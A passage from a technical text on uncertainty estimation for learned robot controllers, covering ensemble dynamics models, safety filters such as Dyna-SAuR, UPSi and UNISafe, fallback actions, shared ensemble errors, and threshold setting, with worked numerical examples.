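The collision rate hardly changed there, at 9.5% compared with 9.6%, but on held-out scenes from the training dataset it rose from 1.9% to 2.3%, which Marvi and colleagues attribute to more active driving. Training on uncertain situations therefore made the cars better at completing their journeys, but not clearly safer. The finished policy doesn't calculate uncertainty while driving, so it can't refuse an action because it is uncertain.

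## Learned dynamics, safety filters and fallback actions

Q-values and collision predictors reduce the consequences of an action to one number, whereas a dynamics model predicts the states that follow. It predicts the next state from the current state and an action, then repeats this from its own prediction to produce an imagined trajectory, or rollout. A controller can check the rollout for collisions and for places where the model is unreliable, so the robot can turn away before reaching them.

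### Rolling an ensemble forward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) planned with an ensemble of five dynamics models, each trained on its own bootstrap resample of the recorded steps. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance estimates how random the next state is, while disagreement between the networks reflects uncertainty from limited data, as it does for Q-values.

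To score a sequence of actions, the planner makes many copies of the current state, called particles. For each particle, it picks a network, draws a next state from that network's prediction and repeats this to the end of the sequence. The score is the average reward over the particles, and the rest is standard model predictive control. On a simulated running robot, this method needed an eighth as much data as a leading method without a dynamics model.

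A particle can switch to a new random network at every step or keep the same one throughout. Suppose a robot drifts sideways at random, with a variance of 4 square centimetres per step. The networks predict this variance correctly but disagree about the average drift, also with a variance of 4. The standard deviation of the robot's position then grows as follows:

| | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
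|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 2.0 cm | 6.3 cm | 20 cm |
| Rollouts with a new network at each step | 2.8 cm | 8.9 cm | 28 cm |
| Rollouts with one network throughout | 2.8 cm | 21 cm | 201 cm |

A particle that keeps the same network throughout a rollout repeats that network's error at every step, so disagreement between particles grows quickly. Switching networks during the rollout lets some of the errors cancel, but the predicted trajectories still spread out more than the real robot's do.

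Errors in a dynamics model do more harm than errors in ordinary prediction, because the planner searches for actions with good predicted results. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through a glass door, the planner may choose that route because it is the shortest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three responses to high disagreement: planning conservatively, shortening the rollouts or collecting more real data.

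### Penalising uncertain plans

A conservative planner can add a multiple λ of the networks' disagreement to the cost of each plan. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this on a simulated robot crossing a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot sensed its surroundings with 32 laser beams. At each step, the planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions by their final distance from the goal plus λ times a risk term. These were the collision rates with four different risk terms, over 200 episodes per setting:

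| Risk term | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the next state | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Output of a collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Predicted distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The rise from 26% to 34% could be chance, since it is less than two standard errors if the episodes are treated as independent. But the penalty clearly didn't help, while every other risk term did. Wang explains that the networks disagreed where motion was hard to predict. This had little to do with how close the robot was to an obstacle (the correlation was 0.11), because driving into a wall is easy to predict.

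When disagreement between the networks was the risk term, the planner's cost function had no other term for collisions, so it did not penalise a crash that all the networks predicted. The experiment is therefore evidence against replacing a collision estimate with disagreement, but not against using both. Wang limits the finding to robots that observe only part of their surroundings, and notes that uncertainty penalties work better when the robot observes the full state and its motion is smooth.

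### Cutting rollouts short

Another response is to stop a rollout once it becomes unreliable. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called Infoprop, which removes ignorance from the imagined motion and keeps a separate count of it. For a state described by one number, each step works as follows:

1. Combine the networks' predictions into one mean μ̄ and one variance σ̄², giving more weight to networks that predict a smaller variance. The variance σ̄² represents chance.
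2. Calculate the average squared distance d² of the networks' means from μ̄, which represents ignorance.
3. Pick a network at random and draw a next state ŝ from its prediction.
4. Pull ŝ towards the combined mean and draw the next state s′ of the rollout:

$$K = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + d^2}, \qquad s' \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\bar\mu + K(\hat s - \bar\mu),\ (1-K)\,\bar\sigma^2\big).$$

In the drifting example, σ̄² and d² are both 4, so K is 0.5. The draws ŝ have a variance of 8. Halving their distance from the mean reduces this to 2, and the final draw adds (1 − 0.5) × 4 = 2. The total is 4, which is the variance due to chance alone, so the imagined robot drifts as much as the real one.

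The added variance, (1 − K)σ̄², is zero when the networks agree and approaches σ̄² when they disagree widely. Infoprop converts it into bits of information lost to the disagreement and stops the rollout if a single step loses too much, which happens in unfamiliar situations. It also stops the rollout if the total loss across steps gets too high, because many small errors can make a long rollout useless even in familiar situations.

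The method assumes that, wherever the rollout continues, the networks' average prediction is right and the networks don't underestimate how random the outcomes are. If all the networks share the same error, neither stopping rule detects it.

Infoprop has also worked on hardware. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe a small self-balancing unicycle robot that learned to race from Infoprop rollouts. After 11 minutes of real driving, its policy clearly outperformed a conventional model predictive controller. This is good evidence that long rollouts can be accurate enough to train a real robot, but the experiment tested speed rather than safety.

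### Dyna-SAuR

Stopping a rollout keeps bad predictions out of the training data, but the real robot can still drive into places the model doesn't cover. A safety filter can prevent this by checking each proposed action and replacing any it classifies as unsafe. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues introduced Dyna-SAuR in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It trains a filter and a control policy together, and the filter learns to avoid both failures and situations where the model is uncertain.

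Their method depends on distinguishing safe states from viable ones. A state is safe if the failure has not happened yet. It is viable if some policy can very probably keep the system safe for a set length of time. When a car rolls over the edge of a slope too steep for its engine, its state stops being viable, but it remains safe until the car crashes at the bottom. A filter that checked only whether states were safe would therefore intervene too late.

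The system must also stay where the model is reliable. With H(s, a) for the information that Infoprop loses in one step, the allowed combinations of state and action are

$$\{(s,a) : H(s,a) \le \lambda_1 \ \text{ and } \ s \text{ is safe}\}.$$

The condition on H defines the "sufficiently certain set". In training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for every step the system stays inside the allowed set. If the system leaves, the filter receives a reward of −100 and the rollout ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, this penalty is as large as the total discounted reward for staying inside forever. The filter therefore learns to act well before the system reaches the boundary, while it can still keep the system inside.

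In the simplest case, the action is a single number, such as a force between −1 and 1 on a cart. The filter outputs a number u whose sign selects a direction and whose size sets how strict the filter is. For positive u, it allows only forces of at least 2u − 1. If u is 0.75, the force must be at least 0.5, so a proposed force of −0.3 becomes 0.5. If u is 0.1, the filter allows any force of at least −0.8, so −0.3 passes unchanged. A small penalty on the size of u keeps the filter from being stricter than necessary.

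Training repeats this cycle:

1. Fit an ensemble of seven dynamics networks to all the real data so far.
2. Train the filter entirely in rollouts, where it has to correct the previous control policy with added noise, and also purely random actions.
3. Train the control policy in rollouts and on the real system for 40,000 steps, with the filter correcting its actions. The policy loses reward in proportion to the size of each correction.
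4. Add the new data and start again, training both the filter and the control policy from scratch.

As data accumulate, the certain set grows and the filter allows more.

Eisele and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In the first, a cart balancing a pole had to reach a goal near the end of its track without hitting the end or letting the pole tilt more than 24 degrees. In the second, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six joints to control had to keep its height and body tilt within limits.

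They compared Dyna-SAuR with a standard method that limits the average number of failures, a method that learns a filter without a dynamics model, and Infoprop without a filter. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run on the cart task, and at least 100 times fewer failures in training than every other method on both tasks. Of the three safety methods, it earned the most reward on the cart task and matched the best on the walker. Infoprop without a filter earned more on both tasks but had no protection against failure.

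The failure counts leave out any failures during initial data collection. Dyna-SAuR needs 30,000 recorded steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker before it can train its first filter, and the researchers collected these without any safety constraint. The comparison is fair, since the other methods had the same number of steps, or the same data, before the counting began. But collecting those steps on a real robot could break it.

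For the cart, Eisele and colleagues also checked whether low disagreement meant accurate prediction, using two slices of the state space. Every combination of state and action they tested inside the certain set had an error below 0.01. The model was also accurate well outside the set, so the set was smaller than it needed to be in those slices. The walker's certain set expanded less, and the walker's performance stopped improving, which the researchers call a limitation in systems with many state variables.

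They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, but they never removed the uncertainty constraint, so the results don't show how many failures the constraint prevented.

### Two tests of the uncertainty constraint

Evidence on that question comes from UPSi, a filter that plans instead of learning a filter policy, which Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) describe in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*. At every step, UPSi searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action. All the states that could result must stay within the safety limits, and K, the ratio from Infoprop, must stay high enough throughout. The plan must also end in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

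On a simulated pendulum, cart and drone, UPSi had fewer failures during training than an earlier ensemble-based filter without a certainty constraint. The improvement was larger for the cart and the drone, which have more state variables and so give the planner more room to exploit the model's errors. The two filters also calculate the possible future states differently, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement. UPSi's predictions are proven to contain every state the system could reach, but the tested version used simplifications that break the formal guarantees. UPSi is also too slow for real-time use.

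*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a safety filter for robots that work from camera images. It uses a model that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how these numbers will change. UNISafe treats an unfamiliar situation as a failure in its own right.

In a simulated example from the UNISafe paper, a car's training data never showed it entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted the result of driving into that region, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. Checking whether the predicted image looks familiar would miss this error, because the image looks normal. UNISafe instead measures how much an ensemble disagrees about the change from one latent state to the next under a given action.

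Each latent state z, with uncertainty u, then gets a safety margin:

$$\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell_{\text{known}}(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\}.$$

The first term is negative in known failures, such as a toppled block. The second is negative when u exceeds the threshold ε, and κ sets its scale. The filter learns to predict the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from then on. For example, if the known-failure margins along a path are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 and the uncertainty margins are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, the lowest is −0.2, so the path counts as a failure even though the model predicts no accident. If the robot can't avoid a negative margin after the proposed action, a fallback policy trained on the same margins takes over.

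In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The results over 1,000 attempts were:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Treating unfamiliar situations as failures reduced the failure rate from 30% to 20% with the same dynamics model, so the benefit here comes from the uncertainty estimate. The filter in the last row uses a measure that combines randomness in outcomes with the model's lack of knowledge. It had slightly fewer failures, but the arm often didn't finish, because the filter also blocked actions whose results were random but well understood. About one attempt in five still failed with the best filters.

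Seo and colleagues then used a real robot arm to play Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower without knocking it down. They trained the model on 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter that covered only known failures. In another demonstration, a person controlled the arm, and UNISafe corrected risky movements but left careful ones unchanged.

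### When a fallback is safe

All these filters assume that a safe action exists and that the controller can find it. A fallback that works in one place can be dangerous in another. Braking hard, for example, can cause a rear-end collision. If two cars travel at 30 metres per second and the first brakes as hard as it can, a second driver who takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of 30 metres to avoid a collision. With a gap of 20 metres, the cars collide. Stopping inside an intersection is also dangerous, so Hoel and colleagues' truck used that fallback only if it could stop before the intersection.

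The alarm must also come early enough for the fallback to work. In Dyna-SAuR, for example, no action can keep the walker below the height limit once it has jumped too hard, so the filter has to act before take-off.

Dyna-SAuR and UNISafe deal with late alarms by looking ahead, whereas the refusal thresholds on Hoel and colleagues' trucks apply only to the current decision. Looking ahead works only if the rollout includes the danger, and it won't include a pedestrian who hasn't come into view. In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, the ensemble predicted only what the sensors would detect. When half of the neighbouring vehicles were hidden at each step, the ensemble members disagreed so little that the extra guidance dropped to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps. A safety filter based on the same ensemble would not have reacted to the hidden vehicles.

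A fallback can share the errors of the alarm that triggers it if both rely on the same learned model. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains one policy to do the task and a second to return the robot to safety. A network estimates the risk of a future failure and triggers the recovery policy when that risk is high. The recovery policy learns to minimise the same estimate. On a real robot arm that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, this method traded off successes against failures about three times as well as the next best method. But if the network assigns a low risk to moving towards a glass door, it won't trigger the recovery policy, and a recovery triggered by something else could steer the robot into the door.

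The filters based on dynamics models have a related weakness. Dyna-SAuR's filter trains on rollouts that end as soon as they leave the certain set, so it never learns how to get back. If a push or a new obstacle puts the robot outside the set, the filter's output is an extrapolation. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. They recommend a separate monitor for the whole system.

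UPSi's planning approach offers some protection, because every accepted plan ends where a known controller can take over. If the next search finds no acceptable plan, the robot can in principle carry out the rest of the previous one, though that plan may be unsafe if the surroundings have changed since. UPSi requires a working controller from the start, while Dyna-SAuR needs only data and a definition of failure.

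The main kinds of fallback have different requirements:

| Fallback | What it requires | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Surroundings in which a slower robot is safer | In fast traffic, or near someone hostile |
| Steering away | A clear direction that the robot can identify reliably | In dense crowds, or when every direction is unfamiliar |
| Stopping | Enough distance to stop, and a safe place to stand | On a motorway or inside a junction |
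| Separate controller | Sensors and rules that still work when the learned model doesn't | When both controllers use the same faulty sensor |
| Human takeover | An alert person with a good view, working controls and time to act | When the danger is sudden or the connection is slow |

A separate controller is the only automatic option in the table that can work without the learned model, but it can easily share the learned policy's perception errors. A rule-based controller that gets its obstacle positions from the same camera network as the policy will miss the same obstacles. A laser scanner or a bumper switch would provide independent information, although a bumper switch helps only at speeds where contact does no harm.

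Human takeover is the slowest fallback. The pilot in Kahn and colleagues' quadrotor experiments watched throughout and could intervene at once, but a passenger who has stopped paying attention first has to understand the situation. If this takes three seconds, a car at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres, so it needs another fallback until the person is ready. Where a lower speed is safe, slowing down early makes the other fallbacks easier. At half the speed, a vehicle needs a quarter of the braking distance, and a person has twice as long to take over before it reaches the same obstacle.

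## Why the members can agree and be wrong

When every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, their predictions stay close together, so nothing triggers the fallback and the robot carries on as if the situation were familiar. This can happen with ordinary training on ordinary data.

Suppose a robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so that from speed v it stops within v²/4 metres. It has braked hundreds of times at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and three networks have learned to predict the stopping distance from the speed. Networks with the most common type of unit build their curves out of straight pieces, so beyond the last reading each one eventually continues in a straight line. The average slope between the last two readings is 1.25, and the three networks continue at 1.20, 1.25 and 1.30:

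| | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True stopping distance (m) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 9.00 |
| Member A | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 5.85 |
| Member B | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 6.00 |
| Member C | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 6.15 |

At 6 metres per second, the members' mean predicted stopping distance is 6 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.12 metres, but the robot needs 9 metres to stop. Even with a safety margin of four standard deviations, it would start braking 6.5 metres from a wall and hit it at 3.2 metres per second. Resampling the data would not help, because every resample would contain many readings at each of the three speeds.

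For members f_m with mean μ and variance σ², and a true value y, the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - y)^2 = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2 .$$

In the example this is 9 + 0.015. Disagreement measures only the second term, so it doesn't detect an error that all the members share, which appears only in the first. The same holds for Q-values. Zhang and colleagues note that noise common to identical networks doesn't change the gap between their mean and their minimum.

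### Where a shared error comes from

The braking networks share an assumption about how the curve continues. Networks with the same design, training method and data often extrapolate alike. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

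The members can also share an error where data are plentiful. Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on an artificial regression problem in which regularisation, a penalty that favours simple functions, kept the networks from fitting part of the true curve. In that region the epistemic estimate stayed low and the aleatoric estimate rose, although the data contained almost no noise. The aleatoric estimate rose because a learned variance reflects all training errors, so a persistent error of 0.5 metres becomes a predicted variance of 0.25 square metres. A robot with a limit on aleatoric uncertainty might still stop, but it would treat a correctable error as random noise.

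Training can also discard the information that would reveal a new situation. This is the glass-door problem of heads on shared layers, but separate networks can have it too if they all drop a detail that didn't help them in training. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, for example, three members predict from the output of one frozen image encoder, and the paper cautions that models with learned encoders may behave differently.

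Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested spectral normalisation as a remedy for lost features. It limits how strongly each layer can stretch its inputs, and it helped the networks' internal features preserve the distances between inputs. The researchers combined real tables of measurements with invented targets so that they could calculate the expected error of each prediction given the available data. For four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalisation raised the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and expected error by about 0.1. (A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities order the inputs identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) But it did not improve the estimates of ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, so keeping inputs apart inside each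 network evidently doesn't make the networks disagree about them.

Sometimes the networks' inputs lack the information they need. If the robot's brakes wear down to half their strength, every member still predicts a stopping distance of 2.25 metres at 3 metres per second, but the robot now needs 4.5. The uncooperative pedestrians in Lütjens and colleagues' test posed the same problem. A larger ensemble can't solve it, because the members have been trained correctly to give the same prediction for that input. The robot needs another input, such as a record of how it slowed down the last time it braked.

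### What the spread measures

If disagreement were Bayesian uncertainty, it would depend on the evidence and a stated prior belief. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this with image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They trained ten five-network ensembles on small photographs and three on the larger ImageNet collection. As expected, the members disagreed more about pictures from other collections, but each network's own probabilities were also less decisive on those pictures.

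The researchers then compared familiar and shifted pictures on which the individual networks were equally unsure. The networks disagreed almost equally on both kinds, with differences that were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. In these classifiers, disagreement therefore added little information beyond a single network's probabilities. With exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, variance stays higher on unfamiliar inputs even after the same adjustment for individual uncertainty.

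The variance among the ensemble's members predicted where a larger network would do better. Abe and colleagues measured how much each prediction improved when they averaged four networks, and how much it improved when they used one larger network instead. The improvement from averaging equals the members' variance, as the formula for the average squared error shows. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar pictures and 0.76 on shifted ones.

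These results only partly apply to robots. The shifted pictures showed the same kinds of object as the training pictures, so the change was milder than meeting an oncoming vehicle on a one-way road. An ordinary Q-network also provides no uncertainty estimate of its own that could replace the ensemble's.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a related result for regression. Their models compute D random features of the input and train only the final weights, with more features than the N training records. With no penalty on the weights, the average of infinitely many such models is the same as a single infinitely wide model, h_∞. The variance across members is therefore

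$$\mathrm{Var}\big[h(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\big],$$

which is the expected squared change in the prediction if an infinitely wide model replaced a member. The members scatter around the wide model's prediction, and that prediction can be as wrong as the 6 metres in the braking example.

If the random features follow a normal distribution, the ensemble's variance is proportional to the Bayesian variance, so it ranks inputs correctly. Its size still depends on the number of features, D, because it is divided by D − N − 1, where N is the number of training records. With six records, going from 200 features to 2,000 makes the variance about ten times smaller, although the evidence is the same. With ordinary network units, the ranking can also be wrong. Dern and colleagues plotted both variances for six records and 200 features, and the two curves differed substantially.

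The members' disagreement also depends on the scale of their starting weights, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* shows for linear models with more weights than records. In the earlier model with two slopes and data only at (1, 0), gradient descent without a penalty never changes the second slope, so each member keeps its random starting value for that slope. If these values have standard deviation α, the members' variance at (0, 1) is α². A Bayesian whose prior has standard deviation τ would calculate τ². With τ = 1, the ensemble's variance is 1% of the Bayesian variance when α = 0.1 and 100 times the Bayesian variance when α = 10.

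Disagreement can still indicate prediction error near the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared the two in learned dynamics models. Their rank correlation was 0.678 for behaviour similar to the training data, but only 0.027 for random behaviour. Adding a score for how close a situation was to the training data improved the ranking.

### Larger networks, less disagreement

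Engineers often use larger networks to improve accuracy, but this can make ensemble members disagree less. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied the size of image classifiers and the amount of training data, using ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout. On handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew. The researchers had expected it to fall with more data but rise with more weights, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

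On small photographs, the estimated uncertainty was low for large networks trained on little data, where it should have been highest. Fellaji and Pennerath call this the "epistemic uncertainty hole". In this region, the estimate was higher on average for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones, so using it to detect unfamiliar pictures was worse than guessing. They could not explain why the same happened with small networks trained on a lot of data. The larger networks were relatively more accurate, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem.

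*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests that a wide network averages over many internal parts, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. The average of M independent members has 1/M the variance of a single member, so whole ensembles agree with one another more closely than single networks do. Kirsch compared ten ensembles fitted to four noisy points on a curve. As each ensemble grew from one network to 64, the differences between their averages almost vanished, even far from the data.

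To test this idea, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide digit classifier by keeping different subsets of its weights. These networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained ones. Results with larger ready-made image classifiers were mixed, and Kirsch says they don't prove the explanation. Averaging is a different problem from the loss of features, since disagreement also collapsed between groups of random forests, which combine decision trees and learn no internal features.

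A smaller spread can be as useful as a larger one. When Kirsch made the digit classifiers wider, they disagreed less on every kind of picture, but their disagreement became slightly better at distinguishing digits from clothing. A robot that kept its old uncertainty threshold after such a change could still be in danger, because its uncertainty estimate might never reach that threshold.

All these experiments except the curve-fitting used image classifiers. There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that their Q-value ensembles also lost most of their variance as the networks widened, but only under one of the two scalings they tried.

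### What priors and diversity penalties repair

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried to fill the hole by giving each member of an image-classifying ensemble a slight preference for a different class. The effect is like adding one invented example of that class for every 20 real ones. With plentiful evidence the members should still largely agree, but with little evidence their preferences pull them apart. These were the results on small photographs, averaged over many sizes of network and training set:

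| | Plain ensemble | With conflicting preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to a larger training set that lowered the estimate | 42% | 98% |
| Steps to a larger network that raised the estimate | 15% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar picture ranked above a familiar one | 69.1% | 74.2% |
| Misclassified picture ranked above a correct one | 74.8% | 74.1% |

Guessing would score 50% in the last two rows. The preferences almost completely corrected the response to data and network size, but they did not make the estimate better at finding the ensemble's mistakes. On photographs of house numbers, they lowered the score from 82.6% to 78.2%.

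A collision predictor would gain little from such preferences if its training records were all safe. Half the members would be trained to slightly favour "collision" and half to slightly favour "no collision". Each member in the first half would minimise −log(1 − p) − 0.05 log p, where p is its predicted probability of collision, which gives p = 0.048. The others would output 0. Every member could reach its minimum by giving the same output for every input, so the members could disagree as much about an empty corridor as about a wall half a metre ahead.

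A randomised prior function avoids this because its output varies with the input, and training cancels it only where there are data. In the braking example, priors that curve beyond 3 metres per second would spread the predictions at 6 metres per second. The standard deviation of those predictions would have to grow from 0.12 to 1.5 metres for the true distance to lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so whether it does depends on the prior scale.

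Priors can also help when training has discarded a feature. If each prior network reads the raw image through its own layers, it may respond to reflections in a glass door that the trained features leave out. A prior attached to shared trained features can't do this. No prior can detect worn brakes from the speed alone, because the same speed gives the same prior output, which training has already cancelled.

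Reinforcement-learning researchers have also penalised similarity between ensemble members directly. An and colleagues' penalty on similar slopes improved scores when data were scarce. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) penalises similar predictions of average return in an ensemble that helps to control a power network. But training members to differ doesn't ensure that they differ where it matters. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), digit classifiers trained to disagree disagreed only when an easy cue strongly predicted the label, and in one setting they began to agree again later in training.

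Abe and colleagues built ensembles from image classifiers of similar accuracy but different designs, which seems a natural way to avoid shared assumptions. These ensembles did no better on shifted images than single networks that were equally accurate on familiar ones. The test measured the quality of the combined prediction, not how much the members disagreed, so mixed designs might still give better warnings.

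### Separating chance from ignorance

A robot can respond differently to chance and ignorance only if its estimates of the two can vary separately. Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods that split the uncertainty of ImageNet classifiers into these two parts. The rank correlation between the parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. Some correlation is correct, because ambiguous pictures are less common in ImageNet, so the networks should know less about them. The researchers estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

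Suppose a robot has visited two places 100 times each, and its returns have a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 10 in the second. The standard error of the average return is then 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second, so the members should disagree more about the second even though the robot has visited both equally often. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) presents a reinforcement-learning method for teams of agents that uses disagreement, but acknowledges that this disagreement mixes ignorance with the randomness of the other agents' behaviour.

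Besides the correlation between members, the formulas that split uncertainty into chance and ignorance can make ignorance look small. Suppose four of five members are certain that there will be no collision, and the fifth gives a probability of 0.1. The fifth member's disagreement is the only sign of ignorance, but the formulas also count its 0.1 as evidence of chance. The entropy split gives 0.065 nats of chance and 0.033 of ignorance, and the variance split gives 0.018 of chance and 0.0016 of ignorance. Under both splits, this is the smallest amount of chance possible for five predictions with the same mean.

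Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) analysed this effect for the entropy split in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. When members are very confident, the estimate of chance has to exceed the estimate of ignorance. The two estimates constrain each other only where the estimate of chance is below (log 2)/M, which is 0.14 nats for five members and 0.07 for ten. Collision predictors are often in this range because they predict a low risk for most actions. In the researchers' image classifiers, adding members raised the share of uncertainty attributed to ignorance, while using larger networks lowered it to about 20%.

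Pretrained features may make it harder to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compared epistemic estimates from image classifiers with the true aleatoric uncertainty. The rank correlation was 0.985 in a network with pretrained features and 0.312 in one trained from scratch.

The problem looks milder in regression. Wizgall and colleagues used artificial tasks with known true values, in which chance and Bayesian variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. An ordinary ensemble's estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more entangled than the true quantities. *HybridFlow* (2025), which estimates both with a single model, also reports lower correlations than standard methods on three regression datasets.

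A low correlation doesn't make either estimate accurate, though. Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods, and every epistemic estimate followed the Bayesian variance more closely than it followed the prediction's expected error. The methods captured the range of functions that could fit the data but missed the bias in their own predictions, as the ensemble did in the braking example.

Designers can separate ignorance from chance better by changing how they calculate ignorance. In the earlier driving example, Hoel and colleagues' measure of ignorance did not detect the disagreement between a member that always predicted a return of 5 and one that predicted a possible −10. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a measure that takes the variance between members at each quantile, then averages across quantiles. This gives 18.75 for ignorance and leaves the measure of chance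 at 18.75.

Another option is to use a separate tool for each purpose. Mucsányi and colleagues paired the ordinary output of a classifier with a detector that measures how far a picture's features are from the training data. The two estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.15.

### Disagreement about harmless things

An ensemble can also give a false alarm when its members disagree because of an input that doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose the braking networks have a separate input for each wall colour and were trained only between white walls. Training never changes the weights for blue, so they keep their random starting values. Between blue walls at 2 metres per second, the members might predict 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 metres, although the stopping distance is still 1 metre.

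The members' disagreement is justified, because the data doesn't rule out an effect of colour. People know that paint doesn't affect brakes, but the networks don't have this information. The disagreement could look the same if the new input indicated a wet floor, which does affect braking.

Some unnecessary alarms come from measuring the wrong quantity. Suppose three members assign Q-values of 5, 7 and 9 to driving straight, and 1, 3 and 5 to turning. The variance is large for both actions, but every member's value for driving straight is 4 higher than its value for turning. A controller that only has to choose between the two actions could use the variance of the difference between their values, which is zero. To decide whether both actions are too dangerous, it would still need the uncertainty about each value.

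### Faults and attacks

A fault can put a robot in an unfamiliar situation while its sensor readings still look normal. In *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, Banerjee and Goan (2026) hid some of a simulated two-legged robot's sensor readings and also changed how its body responded, for example by delaying its motors. In one severe case, the hidden readings alone reduced performance by 19% and the changed response alone by 27%, but together they reduced it by 77%. The combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by more than 5% of normal performance in only about 13% of 120 configurations.

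To detect faults in a robot, researchers trained five dynamics models on 300 steps of normal walking and compared each prediction with what happened next. The average squared error includes any error that all the models share, so this check can reveal a fault even when the predictions agree. The choice of inputs still mattered, since a motor delay of one step didn't show up until the researchers added the robot's acceleration as an input.

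They also stopped training the models before the test. More data normally fills gaps in what a model has learned, but here further training would have made the models predict the faulty motion accurately, and the warning would have stopped. The warning also comes only after a prediction has failed, as with forecasts of pedestrians.

An attacker can also search for inputs that make the members agree on a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues' real quadrotor used five networks and a 256-pixel camera image. An attacker who knew the networks could calculate how each pixel affects each network's score. For small changes to the image, moving all five scores to chosen values means solving five roughly linear equations with 256 unknowns, which usually have many solutions. Each extra member adds an equation, but a typical camera image has far more pixels than a practical ensemble has members. An attacker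 who doesn't know the networks can sometimes succeed by training similar ones and finding images that fool them, because images that fool one network often fool others trained for the same task.

*UACER* (2025) trains simulated robots against an adversary, using an ensemble of value networks with different designs and starting weights. This training can make a policy more robust to disturbances, but it does not show that disagreement among the networks reveals an attack. Comparing the camera with a laser scanner is a more independent check.

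## Setting the threshold and testing the estimate

Even when disagreement rises in the right places, designers must choose the level at which the controller acts on it. They usually run the trained controller in familiar conditions, record the disagreement at every decision and set the uncertainty threshold near the top of the recorded values. For the car at the intersection, Hoel and colleagues chose a threshold a little above the 99th percentile.

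### False alarms and missed dangers

A threshold exactly at the 99th percentile gives a false alarm in 1% of familiar decisions. The car made four decisions a second, so it would have a false alarm every 25 seconds on average. If false alarms were independent, 55% of 20-second episodes would contain at least one. In practice, high values tend to cluster, so false alarms would affect fewer episodes but last longer in each.

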